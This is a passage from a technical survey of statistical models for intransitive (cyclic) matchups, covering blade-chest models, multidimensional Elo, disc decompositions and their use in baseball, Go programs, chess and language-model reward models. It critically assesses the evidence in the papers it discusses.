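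In simulations with ten players, 100 matches per pair and a mixture of zero and nonzero cyclic effects, the model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds 94% of the time, compared with 16% for a Bayesian version of plain Bradley-Terry and 75% for an earlier intransitive model by Spearing and colleagues (2023), which sorts players and matchups into clusters. The new model took 1.3 seconds per dataset, and the Spearing model took about 1,600. Okahara and colleagues generated the data from their own model, which gives it an advantage. When the simulated data were fully additive, the new model estimated the transitive component about as reliably as Bradley-Terry did, and its intervals for the cyclic component were wider than necessary.

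Okahara and colleagues then applied the model to Major League Baseball results from 2020 to 2025, with 30 teams and typically about 28 games per pair. They estimated a cyclic share of 61%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 73%, which they take as strong evidence that baseball is far from transitive.

To support that conclusion, the estimated cyclic share must be compared with the share that noise alone would produce. The cyclic share is a ratio of squares, so its estimate is always positive, and an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of cycles. Noise is also relatively large in baseball because the teams are close in strength. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 43 Elo points, 28 games per pair would give the raw table a cyclic share of about 50% even with no cyclic matchups. The horseshoe prior should remove much of this noise, but measuring how much would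 require fitting the same model to simulated seasons without cyclic matchups. Pooling six seasons is a further complication because teams get better and worse from year to year.

The evidence from individual triads is weaker. Of the 4,060 triads of teams, only 55 (1.4%) had a circulation whose 95% interval excluded zero. Ordinary 95% intervals would produce about 200 false positives. The model's intervals are more conservative, so some of the 55 may well be real.

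Okahara and colleagues also find that the Los Angeles Dodgers have one of the highest Bradley-Terry scores but a much more moderate score in the new model. They attribute the difference to the team's matchup advantages over most opponents and weaknesses against a few, such as the Houston Astros and the Boston Red Sox. But a team's cyclic terms sum to zero over its opponents, so they cannot raise its average log-odds. The uneven schedule and the new model's priors seem more likely explanations. Advantages over the opponents a team meets most often raise its Bradley-Terry score, and the priors pull scores towards the middle, even for a dominant team with no special matchups.

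## Blade-chest models: an attack vector and a defence vector for each player

The Bayesian model of Okahara and colleagues needs 4,851 cyclic coefficients for 100 players. The blade-chest model in Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims's *Modeling Intransitivity in Matchup and Comparison Data* (2016) instead gives each player a few numbers and computes each matchup from the two players' numbers, so it can forecast matchups even between players who have never met. A two-dimensional model by Causeur and Husson (2005) could not do this. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) describes that model as taking the favourite in each pair from that pair's own results.

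Researchers have since tried blade-chest models on sushi preferences, elections, video games, baseball and votes on Chatbot Arena.

### From blades and chests to win odds

Each player i has a blade vector b_i and a chest vector c_i, with d coordinates each, as well as an ordinary strength s_i. The blade represents where the player attacks and the chest where it is open to attack. In the distance version, i gains if its blade is close to j's chest and j's blade is far from i's chest:

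L_ij = |b_j − c_i|² − |b_i − c_j|² + s_i − s_j,

where L_ij is the log-odds that i beats j. The inner-product version replaces distances with dot products, which multiply matching coordinates and add up the results:

L_ij = b_i·c_j − b_j·c_i + s_i − s_j.

Swapping the players flips the sign of either formula, as it should. If every blade and chest is zero, both reduce to Bradley-Terry.

To represent rock-paper-scissors in two dimensions, Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, suggest placing each player's blade on the chest of the player it beats. For example:

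| Player | Chest | Blade |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | (1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Paper | (−0.5, 0.87) | (1, 0) |
| Scissors | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) |

The chests form an equilateral triangle whose sides have a squared length of 3. Rock's blade is exactly on scissors' chest, while scissors' blade is at a squared distance of 3 from rock's chest. With equal strengths, the log-odds of rock beating scissors are 3 − 0 = 3, which is a win rate of 95%. The other two matchups work the same way. Multiplying all the coordinates by 0.53 gives the 70% game from earlier sections, while larger triangles bring the win rate closer to 100% without reaching it.

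Expanding the squares in the distance formula shows how the two versions are related:

|b_j − c_i|² − |b_i − c_j|² = 2(b_i·c_j − b_j·c_i) + (|c_i|² − |b_i|²) − (|c_j|² − |b_j|²).

The first term is twice the inner-product formula. The rest is the difference between the two players' scores, where a player's score is the squared length of its chest vector minus that of its blade vector. The distance version therefore contains a Bradley-Terry term even without s_i. In the table above, every blade and chest has length 1, so these scores are all zero.

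If the strengths s_i are free, the two versions can produce exactly the same win-rate tables. Multiplying the vectors in the distance version by √2 and adding the extra scores to the strengths gives an inner-product model with the same forecasts. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) states that the inner-product version predicts better in practice. With free strengths, such a difference has to come from the fitting.

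The inner-product version, which is equivalent to multidimensional Elo, can represent rock-paper-scissors in one dimension, with one number for each move's blade and one for its chest. If rock has a blade of 1 and a chest of 0, scissors has a blade of 0 and a chest of 1, and paper has −1 for both, the favoured move in each matchup has log-odds of 1, or a win rate of 73%.

### Fitting the vectors

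The usual method is again maximum likelihood, by gradient descent. In the inner-product version, the update after a match resembles Elo's. If S is the result for player i, E is the forecast and η is the step size, then

- b_i changes by η(S − E)c_j, and c_i changes by −η(S − E)b_j;
- c_j changes by η(S − E)b_i, and b_j changes by −η(S − E)c_i.

After i beats j, i's blade moves in the direction of j's chest, and i's chest moves in the direction opposite to j's blade. Each step's size depends on how surprising the result was and on the length of the opponent's vector. If all the vectors start at zero, they never move, so the fit has to start from small random values.

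Fitting a blade-chest model from different starting values can give different answers. The log loss of a Bradley-Terry model is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the scores, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Makhijani and Ugander prove that if a model computes win probabilities from the two players' own parameters, it can't both have a convex log loss and represent a majority cycle.

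Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. If we average the parameters of these three matchups, the first and second players both have the average of A's, B's and C's parameters, so the forecast must be 50%. But if the penalty for a win by the first player were bowl-shaped, the penalty at this average could be no higher than the mean of the penalties in the three matchups. The forecast would then have to be above 50%, which is a contradiction, so the penalty cannot be bowl-shaped.

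The proof doesn't cover models with separate parameters for pairs or triangles. In the model of Okahara and colleagues, for example, the log-odds are a sum of coefficients, so the log loss is still convex, and any local minimum is a global one. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, avoid the problem by estimating the whole table of probabilities directly, assuming that a few vectors per player would nearly reproduce it. This also makes the fit a convex optimisation problem.

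Blade-chest models also need regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps the model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies only to the blades and chests, a very strong one reduces the model to Bradley-Terry. Duan and colleagues, whose model has no separate strengths, penalise the squared length of each player's vector, so a very strong penalty pulls all their forecasts to 50%. They choose the penalty's strength and the number of dimensions by cross-validation, trying several settings and keeping the one that best predicts matches left out of the fit.

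### What the data cannot identify

Many different sets of vectors give the same forecasts, so the fitted numbers need careful reading. The next table shows two versions of the one-dimensional rock-paper-scissors model. The second adds 1 to every chest and then subtracts each player's blade from its strength:

| Player | Original blade, chest, strength | New blade, chest, strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
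| Scissors | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Paper | −1, −1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 |

Both versions give log-odds of 1 in all three matchups, but the second gives paper the highest strength and rock the lowest, even though the three players are equally good. Ranking players by the fitted strengths is therefore a mistake unless the blades and the chests each average zero. They can always be shifted to average zero, with the strengths adjusted to compensate. The strengths then equal the row averages from the Hodge decomposition, apart from a constant, and the blade-chest part equals the cyclic component.

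Even after centring, different blade and chest vectors can produce the same forecasts. Doubling every blade and halving every chest leaves the forecasts unchanged, and so does replacing each player's blade with their chest and their chest with the negative of their blade. Makhijani and Ugander write the inner-product formula with the opposite sign from the one above, but changing the sign of every chest gives the same forecasts. Match results alone therefore can't show that a player is strong in attack and weak in defence, even though the vectors' names suggest they can.

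With n players, the model has (2d + 1)n numbers, but only (2d + 1)(n − d − 1) of them are free after one removes all these redundancies (for d up to half of n − 1). Spearing and colleagues put the number of identifiable parameters at 2d(n − 1), which is too low when there are few dimensions for the number of players and too high when there are many. For 100 players and one dimension it gives 198 instead of 294. For three players and two dimensions it gives eight, but three players have only three win rates between them. For 100 players, the corrected count is:

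| Dimensions (d) | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| 0 (Bradley-Terry) | 99 |
| 1 | 294 |
| 2 | 485 |
| 5 | 1,034 |
| 10 | 1,869 |
| 49 | 4,950 |

At 49 dimensions, the model has as many free parameters as there are pairs and can reproduce any table of log-odds. With three or four players, one dimension is enough to do this. A model this flexible needs regularisation to forecast the result for an unplayed pair, because it can fit the other matchups equally well whatever odds it gives that pair.

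According to *Discovering context effects from raw choice data* (2019), the models of Chen and Joachims previously had no convergence or identifiability results, but the results it proves for a broader family of choice models also apply to them.

### Shared matrices and match conditions

Duan and colleagues give each player a single vector μ_i and let all players share two matrices, Σ and Γ:

L_ij = μ_i·Σμ_j + μ_i·Γμ_i − μ_j·Γμ_j.

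The first term describes the interaction between the players, and swapping the players flips its sign because Σ is antisymmetric. The other two terms describe each player's own strength. The model reduces to the inner-product blade-chest model if each player's blade and chest are stacked into one vector, Σ is a fixed matrix that multiplies blades by chests, and Γ approaches zero. Duan and colleagues conclude that their model is more expressive.

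That holds against the version they compare it with, which has no separate strengths, but with strengths included, the blade-chest model is at least as general. A change of coordinates turns any antisymmetric Σ into the fixed one, so the first term is always a blade-chest interaction with half as many dimensions as μ. The remaining terms give each player one number, which a free s_i can match. The shared matrices might still help with fitting, but they add no new patterns of wins and losses.

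Chen and Joachims made a more substantial extension the same year by letting the circumstances of a match change the forecast. Their model, presented in *Predicting Matchups and Preferences in Context* (Chen, 2016), uses features of both the players and the match. Weather might change the odds in tennis, for instance, or someone might prefer different restaurants when choosing on a phone. They report that the model predicted real data from both games and preferences more accurately than existing models.

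Differences in context can also produce a cycle. Suppose three tennis players each favour a different surface. A and B meet only on clay, B and C only on grass, and C and A only on hard courts. The pooled results could form a majority cycle even if a single score per player described the results on each surface exactly. A blade-chest model without context would fit the cycle, but its forecasts would fail if A and B met on grass.

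### Results on preferences, elections and games

Makhijani and Ugander report that in Chen and Joachims's experiments, both versions improved only modestly on Bradley-Terry with a few dimensions, but performed well when the number of dimensions was comparable to the number of players. A model with that many dimensions can reproduce almost any table of results, so separating real matchup effects from noise depends mostly on regularisation.

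Duan and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry, blade-chest and their own model on held-out comparisons from five datasets, including a Street Fighter IV dataset that Chen and Joachims had used. The figures are the percentages of comparisons in which the model's favourite won:

| Dataset | Items | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | Blade-chest | Duan and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A | 10 | 100,000 | 65.49 | 65.51 | 65.51 |
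| Sushi B | 100 | 25,000 | 65.82 | 65.91 | 65.93 |
| Jester (jokes) | 100 | 891,404 | 62.36 | 62.42 | 62.43 |
| Election | 16 | 44,298 | 65.31 | 65.33 | 65.35 |
| Street Fighter IV | 35 | 5,000 | 53.29 | 53.29 | 53.55 |

Blade-chest's largest gain over Bradley-Terry is 0.09 percentage points, on Sushi B, and it has no gain on Street Fighter. The margins of error are between 0.2 and 0.8 points, larger than any difference between the two models. The results therefore don't establish an improvement, though Duan and colleagues present them as one. Comparing the models split by split might be more precise, since both are tested on the same data.

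In the Street Fighter data, 34 of the 35 characters took part in at least one observed three-way cycle. But with about eight games per pair (5,000 games over 595 pairs), chance alone produces many cycles. Duan and colleagues left out a dataset from the game Dota because its 10,442 records, spread over 757 players, were too few to predict many of the pairs better than random guessing.

Accuracy is also an insensitive measure for this purpose. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of eight matchups among five players. A transitive model picks the wrong favourite in two of them, but those pairs have played only three games each, while the others have played fifteen each. Correcting both mistakes raises accuracy by about two percentage points, from 64.6% to 66.7%. Correcting a forecast from 84% to 75% improves a model's log loss but doesn't change its accuracy.

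### Grouped matchups in baseball

Spearing and colleagues used held-out log loss in their study of American League baseball. They also proposed a different way to reduce the number of parameters, the clustering model that Okahara and colleagues later used as a comparison. It adds a term θ_ij to the usual difference between scores, but all the pairs share a small number of values for θ. If there is one positive value, for example, each pair's θ is that value, its negative or zero. Teams also share a small number of skill levels. The number of levels is unknown, so the fitting procedure adds, removes, splits and merges groups, and averages over the results.

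For the 2018 season, the data favoured a single positive value of θ and about eight skill levels above or below the reference team's. Plain Bradley-Terry had a prior probability of 14% and an estimated posterior probability of zero. The largest matchup effect that Spearing and colleagues discuss is Baltimore's against Tampa Bay, at 0.78 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.22. Baltimore won 11 of the teams' 19 games despite being ranked lower. Tampa Bay moved from sixth under Bradley-Terry to fifth under the new model, because the matchup effect accounts for part of its poor record against Baltimore.

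Spearing and colleagues analysed nine seasons separately. For each one they fitted the models to a random 70% of the games, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows how much each model reduced log loss compared with a coin toss, in thousandths per game, with 95% intervals from the random splits:

| Season | Bradley-Terry | Blade-chest | Grouped matchups |
|---|---|---|---|
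| 2010 | 17 (15 to 18) | 17 (2 to 27) | 44 (38 to 46) |
| 2011 | 15 (13 to 17) | 17 (−1 to 26) | 46 (33 to 49) |
| 2012 | 14 (11 to 16) | 24 (8 to 33) | 49 (44 to 53) |
| 2013 | 23 (21 to 25) | 33 (13 to 42) | 64 (36 to 69) |
| 2014 | 9 (7 to 11) | 10 (−12 to 21) | 39 (29 to 45) |
| 2015 | 5 (2 to 7) | 9 (−14 to 17) | 34 (12 to 45) |
| 2016 | 10 (8 to 12) | 18 (2 to 30) | 42 (32 to 55) |
| 2017 | 13 (11 to 15) | 13 (−4 to 22) | 36 (10 to 50) |
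| 2018 | 46 (44 to 47) | 48 (19 to 56) | 73 (65 to 79) |

Blade-chest never does worse than Bradley-Terry on these central figures, and does clearly better in 2012 and 2013. But it is much less reliable, and in four seasons its interval includes results worse than a coin toss. The grouped model has the best result in every season, and its total gain over the coin toss is 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry.

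The grouped model beats Bradley-Terry by about 0.031 per game on average, a surprisingly large margin for baseball. By the one-eighth rule from the previous section, even a model that knew every matchup effect exactly would gain that much only if the effects were about 0.5 in log-odds, enough to give one team a 62% chance of winning an otherwise even game. The grouped model has to estimate the effects from about 14 training games for each pair of teams in the same division and about four for each other pair, so the true effects would have to be even larger.

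Some of the gain may come from grouping the teams' skills rather than from modelling cycles. As a rule of thumb, estimating p free parameters from N games adds about p/(2N) to held-out log loss. With 15 teams and roughly 800 training games, this adds about 0.009 per game to Bradley-Terry's loss, and grouping the skills could remove part of that. Measuring how much would require a model with grouped skills but no matchup effects, which the comparison doesn't include.

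Random splits could also favour the grouped model. Baseball teams usually meet in series of several games on consecutive days, and random splitting puts games from the same series in both the training and the test data. A matchup effect could then reflect an injury or a good week, which would help predict the other games in that series. Training on earlier games and testing on later ones would show whether the effects last.

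### How many dimensions to use

Makhijani and Ugander write that very little is known about how many dimensions a blade-chest model should have. Among 15 baseball teams, Bradley-Terry has 14 free parameters, a one-dimensional blade-chest model has 39 and a two-dimensional one has 60. By the same rule of thumb, with 800 training games and no regularisation, noise would worsen these models' predictions by about 0.009, 0.024 and 0.038 per game. Bradley-Terry's average gain over a coin toss was only 0.017. The first blade-chest dimension would have to capture real matchup effects worth about 0.015 per game just to offset the noise it adds.

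The best number of dimensions depends on the amount of data as well as on the game, because the estimation error that an extra dimension adds shrinks as matches accumulate, while its benefit does not. A dimension that makes predictions worse after one season may improve them after five, provided the matchups stay the same. Cross-validation can choose the number for a given dataset, but that number may not be best for a larger one.

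Makhijani and Ugander's alternative, the majority-vote model, fixes the number of dimensions in advance. It gives each player an odd number of attributes, compares the players on each attribute with some noise, and awards the match to whoever wins on more of them. Three attributes are enough to represent any win rates among three players, and cycles of any length. Their theorem still applies, so the log loss isn't bowl-shaped. In the baseball study, the majority-vote model's total gain over a coin toss was about 6% larger than blade-chest's, and its intervals stayed above zero in every season.

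## Multidimensional Elo and disc ratings

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps each player's Elo score and adds a vector that describes the player's matchups. With two extra numbers per player, x and y, the log-odds that i beats j are

L_ij = s_i − s_j + (x_i y_j − y_i x_j).

The expression in brackets is an antisymmetric product, so its sign flips when the two players swap places. It is the same as the one-dimensional inner-product blade-chest formula, with x as the blade and y as the chest. Each further pair of numbers adds another such product, which is equivalent to adding a blade-chest dimension. Chen and Joachims arrived at the formula by modelling attack and defence, while Balduzzi and colleagues did so by looking for a short summary of the cyclic component.

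### Why the extra numbers come in pairs

Rating each player on several skills and adding them up with fixed weights is equivalent to ordinary Elo, however many skills are used, because each player's total is a single number. If attack counts for 0.6 and defence for 0.4, for example, the log-odds of i beating j are i's weighted total minus j's. A model can represent a cycle only if the value of one player's skill depends on the opponent's skills, which requires multiplying one player's numbers by the other's.

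One extra number per player is not enough. The only product it allows, x_i x_j, stays the same when the players swap places, but the log-odds must change sign. With two numbers, x_i y_j − y_i x_j does change sign. A third number, z, adds nothing. It allows two more expressions of the same form, one from y and z and one from z and x, but any weighted sum of the three depends only on the players' positions in a certain plane, so two numbers per player give the same forecasts after a change of axes. More generally, an antisymmetric matrix always has even rank.

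To choose the numbers, Balduzzi and colleagues first remove the transitive component with the Hodge decomposition. They then apply the Schur decomposition, which splits any antisymmetric table into a sum of pieces of the form λ(x_i y_j − y_i x_j). For a given number of pieces, keeping those with the largest λ approximates the cyclic component with the least squared error in the log-odds. With eight players, the cyclic component has at most three pieces, and the two-dimensional version of the model keeps one.

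Balduzzi and colleagues also require the x values and the y values to average zero across the players. This removes the ambiguity that makes uncentred blade-chest strengths misleading, so the scores can be read as average log-odds. They also require x and y to be uncorrelated with the scores, which does not always work. With three players, if x and y each average zero and are uncorrelated with each other, only a constant list is uncorrelated with both, so all three scores would have to be equal. The model covers the same win-rate tables as blade-chest only if this condition is dropped.

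### Rock-paper-scissors on a circle

Each player's x and y can be plotted as a point. If player i is at distance ρ_i from the origin and at angle θ_i, the matchup term becomes

x_i y_j − y_i x_j = ρ_i ρ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i).

A player has an advantage over opponents up to 180 degrees anticlockwise from it and a disadvantage against the rest. The advantage is greatest at 90 degrees. Its size is the area of the parallelogram that the two players' points form with the origin.

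In the disc representation of the 70% rock-paper-scissors game, the three players have equal scores and lie 120 degrees apart on one circle. A 70% win rate requires log-odds of 0.847, and the sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so the squared radius is 0.847/0.866, or about 0.98.

| Player | Angle | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | 0.99 | 0 |
| Scissors | 120° | −0.49 | 0.86 |
| Paper | 240° | −0.49 | −0.86 |

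For rock against scissors, the product is 0.99 × 0.86 − 0 × (−0.49), or about 0.85. The other two matchups have the same log-odds because each is the same 120-degree step around the circle.

### The update after one match

After each match, the scores change as in Elo and the vectors as in the blade-chest model. The vector update adds η(S − E)y_j to x_i and subtracts η(S − E)x_j from y_i. Player j's vector follows the same rule, with j's own result and forecast. Suppose scissors beats rock in the game above, with η = 0.1. For rock, S is 0 and E was 0.70, so S − E is −0.70. Rock's vector moves from (0.99, 0) to (0.93, −0.03), and scissors' from (−0.49, 0.86) to (−0.49, 0.79). Rock's score falls by 0.07 and scissors' rises by the same amount. The upset mostly changes the forecast for the pair that played. Rock's forecast against scissors drops from 70% to 64%, while the forecasts for the other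 two matchups each rise from 70% to 70.7%.

In their code, Balduzzi and colleagues use a step size of 16 for the scores and 1 for the vectors. Like their step sizes for plain Elo, these values leave out the factor of 174 and need rescaling before use.

### A cycle among Go programs

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the two-dimensional version on eight Go programs: seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Zen, one of the strongest programs before AlphaGo. They measured the error of a predicted win-rate table as the square root of the sum of its squared errors. It was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo. Spread over the 56 entries of the table, that is a typical error of about 11 percentage points for Elo and 5 for the extension. The log loss fell from 1.41 to 1.27. (A coin toss scores 0.69 per match, so these must be totals of some kind.)

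Three of the programs form a majority cycle. One AlphaGo variant uses only a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another uses only a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Matchup | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

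Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups, while multidimensional Elo predicts all three correctly. The cycle depends on Zen. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), which first reported the cycle, found no intransitive behaviour among the AlphaGo versions alone.

The test is too small to establish much beyond this example. Eight programs make 28 pairs. Elo has seven free parameters and the two-dimensional version has 18, so the latter should fit more closely. Elo leaves 21 degrees of freedom, and the extension's 11 additional parameters would remove more than half of Elo's squared error even if that error were all noise. The actual reduction was 83%. Balduzzi and colleagues mention no held-out games, so the comparison appears to be in-sample. They also don't give the number of games per pair. Zen's 60% win rate against the value network is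 the closest to even in the cycle, and it would take about 100 games to distinguish it from 50%.

### The disc decomposition

Multidimensional Elo gives the scores first claim on the data, and the vectors describe only what the scores leave over. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that this order does not always give the closest approximation, but prefer it because average performance is easy to understand. Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate score. They apply the Schur decomposition to the whole log-odds table, so that each piece has the form

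L_ij = u_i v_j − v_i u_j.

They call a game with log-odds of this form a disc game. If every v equals 1, the formula becomes u_i − u_j, so Elo is a special case in which all the players lie on a straight line that misses the origin. The models build on one another, and each model in this table includes the one above it:

| Model | Free parameters for 100 players |
|---|---|
| Elo | 99 |
| One disc | 197 |
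| Two-dimensional extension of Elo | 294 |
| Two discs | 390 |

Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players in a single disc game either have a strict order with no cycles or all belong to one cycle. They have a strict order if the origin is outside the smallest convex shape that contains all their points. If the origin is inside, each player beats the next in order of angle, forming a cycle through all of them. The result excludes the case where the origin lies exactly on the edge. One disc therefore cannot describe a champion who beats three players that form a cycle among themselves, because a player can only have the advantage over opponents in one half of the plane, and the three members of a cycle never all fit in one half.

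In the ordered case, one can rotate the picture until every v is positive. Dividing each u by its v then gives

L_ij = v_i v_j (u_i/v_i − u_j/v_j).

Bertrand and colleagues call u/v the player's strength and v its consistency. The player with the higher strength is always the favourite, and the product v_i v_j is the pair's decisiveness, which sets how large the advantage is. Take the earlier example in which A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Elo ranks B above A, but a single disc reproduces all three win rates with A on top:

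| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.94 | 0.07 |
| B | 1.47 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A is the strongest player, but its consistency is so low that all its matches are close. The Hodge decomposition gives this table a cyclic share of 33%, but the disc decomposition represents it without a cyclic part.

Under the same formula, a match changes i's strength by η(S − E)v_i v_j and its consistency by η(S − E)v_j times i's lead in strength over j. Both players' consistency rises when the stronger player wins and falls after an upset. Low consistency makes later strength updates smaller, since a surprising result involving an erratic player is weaker evidence about strength.

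However, a single disc cannot describe every game that has no cycles. In the pool of 30 players where the better player always wins 60% of the time, the disc that best fits the log-odds places the players in the correct order around half a circle, six degrees apart. It accounts for 84% of the squared log-odds, compared with 69% for single scores. But it gives the best player a 51% chance against both the runner-up and the worst player, because the sine is as small near 180 degrees as near zero. When two players are 15 places apart, it gives the better one a 63% chance.

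Further discs can correct these errors. Any log-odds table is a sum of discs, and Bertrand and colleagues proved that at most one of them is transitive. If two were, one could rotate both so that all their v values were positive, and the dot product of the two lists of v values would be positive. But the decomposition makes the lists orthogonal, so their dot product must be zero. In the 30-player pool, every disc after the largest is therefore cyclic, although the pool contains no majority cycles. A cyclic disc, like a nonzero cyclic component, does not prove that a majority cycle exists.

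### Fitting discs to real tables

Real win-rate tables have gaps, and some pairs have a win rate of 0% or 100%, which makes the log-odds infinite. Bertrand and colleagues deal with gaps by adding up the error only over pairs that have played. For the extreme win rates they use log loss, which compares probabilities and so never needs the log-odds of the observed rate. (Fitted values can still grow without limit if nothing in the data holds them back, just as an unbeaten player's Bradley-Terry score does.)

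The fitting method alternates between u and v. With v fixed, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the u values, so finding the best u is a convex problem, and the same is true of v with u fixed. As in blade-chest models, the joint problem is not convex. The method adds later discs one at a time, with a penalty that keeps them close to orthogonal to the earlier ones.

To test the method, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in various win-rate tables and had each model predict them. One set of tables was artificial, mixing the log-odds of an Elo game with those of a cyclic disc game. Here are the typical errors on hidden entries, in percentage points, computed as the square root of the reported mean squared error:

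| Weight on the Elo game | Elo | One disc | Two discs | Multidimensional Elo, as tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 10 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5.0 | 19 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.8 |

One disc does well when the Elo game's weight is at either extreme but hardly improves on Elo when the weight is 50% or 75%, as its all-or-nothing nature would suggest. Two discs do much better. They can represent all five tables exactly, so their remaining errors must come from the fitting procedure.

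The last column is not a fair test of multidimensional Elo. Bertrand and colleagues fitted the model to win rates with squared error, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues define it on log-odds. This is why the fitted version misses a pure Elo game by five points, even though the original model includes Elo as a special case. Each mixture is an Elo game plus one disc in log-odds, which is the formula for two-dimensional multidimensional Elo. The model could have reproduced every row if it had been fitted to log-odds.

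The same caveat applies to the results on real games between computer programs, from a collection that Czarnecki and colleagues published in 2020. Averaged over these games, discs predicted hidden entries better than the modified multidimensional Elo, despite having fewer parameters. They also predicted better than Elo, and that comparison is sound. The gains were largest in games that people already regard as cyclic, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Extra parameters made predictions worse on randomly generated tables, as expected. They also did not help in Connect Four and a small version of Quoridor, which Bertrand and colleagues say they cannot explain.

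Human results were harder to predict. On tournament records from the strategy game StarCraft II, the extra number per player led to substantial overfitting. Bertrand and colleagues then added a penalty that pulls every v towards 1, and so the model towards Elo. With this penalty the disc model could beat Elo, but by less than on the computer games.

### Are real games transitive but not additive?

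Bertrand and colleagues' main claim is that real-world games are transitive, not additive. Their evidence from human games comes from 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft II games. Most pairs of players have met rarely or never, so they kept only pairs with many games and varied the cutoff. For chess, the largest disc became fully transitive once they required more than 80 games per pair. StarCraft remained less transitive than chess even with a cutoff of 200.

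Their definition of a transitive game requires only that the largest disc be transitive, so the smaller discs can still reverse close matchups and create majority cycles. Raising the cutoff reduces noise, as intended, but also removes pairs, and with them the loops in which a cycle could appear. The chess result supports the idea that a ranked pattern dominates among players who meet often, but it does not rule out smaller cycles.

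The "not additive" half of the claim has better support, since disc ratings predict held-out results more accurately than Elo in many of the computer games. But some of those games are plainly cyclic, so better predictions for them are not evidence that games are transitive. The title fits games like chess much better than the whole collection.

### Estimating the table without choosing a number of dimensions

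Both methods require choosing how many pairs or discs to use. Lee and Chen instead limit the total size of the pieces. They look for the log-odds table that makes the results most probable, subject to a cap on its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For an antisymmetric table, the singular values come in equal pairs, one pair for each piece in the Schur decomposition. Whenever a step of the fitting procedure exceeds the cap, the method subtracts the same amount from the size of every piece and drops those that reach zero. A few large pieces and many weak ones can all remain, so the table need only be approximately low-rank.

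Lee and Chen prove an error bound for this estimate that does not assume stochastic transitivity. If each player meets about m opponents and the number of games per pair is limited, the average squared error in the win rates is, with high probability, at most a constant times C/√m, where C measures how large and complex the true log-odds table is. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for every table of that complexity. The typical error in a win rate therefore shrinks only with the fourth root of m. With such weak assumptions about the matchups, halving the error can take 16 times as many opponents per player.

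The basic theorem assumes that all pairs are equally likely to play, up to a constant factor. Matchmaking by rating breaks this assumption, although Lee and Chen note that a version with a different rate holds without it. In their simulations, with 500 to 2,000 players and at most five games per pair, the method had a lower error than Bradley-Terry in every setting. However, they generated the true tables from random antisymmetric products without individual player scores, which are all that Bradley-Terry models. On real match records, the method did better than Bradley-Terry for StarCraft II and slightly worse for tennis.

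The cap applies to the whole table, including its transitive component, so tightening it pulls every forecast towards 50%. For a nearly additive game, penalizing only the vectors of multidimensional Elo seems the better default.

### The same formula in language-model training

The reward models used to train language models usually give each answer one Bradley-Terry score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead has the network produce a vector for each answer and compares two answers with the antisymmetric product, as in a sum of discs. The network processes each answer once, while models that take both answers as input need a separate run for every pair. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on deliberately cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry does no better than guessing, and consistent gains on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.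 *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds back a separate score, which gives the formula of multidimensional Elo. Huang and colleagues point out that one pair of numbers without a score cannot represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, which asks for the best of four answers, their hybrid model scored 57.6% with a small Gemma model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the best version without a score. With a larger Llama model the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. They give no error bars for these gains, which are not much larger than the changes from minor design choices. For example, removing one constraint on the vectors lowered the Llama result by 1.0 point in one version and raised it by 0.6 in another. The fitted vectors also did not average zero, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the supposedly cyclic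 part carried some of the ranking. Better accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences between answers are cyclic.

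## How much cyclic structure real games contain

Cycles are easy to construct in theory, but how often they occur in real games, and at what skill levels, has to be measured. Much of the work on this starts from the spinning-top hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020. It predicts that players of middling skill will often beat one another in circles, while beginners and experts will be fairly easy to rank. A plot of strategies with strength on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling at each level as the width would then look like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

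Czarnecki and colleagues relied on games between computer programs. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2022) later reported the same shape in human chess, and *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reported it in xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

### Why middling strategies should cycle most

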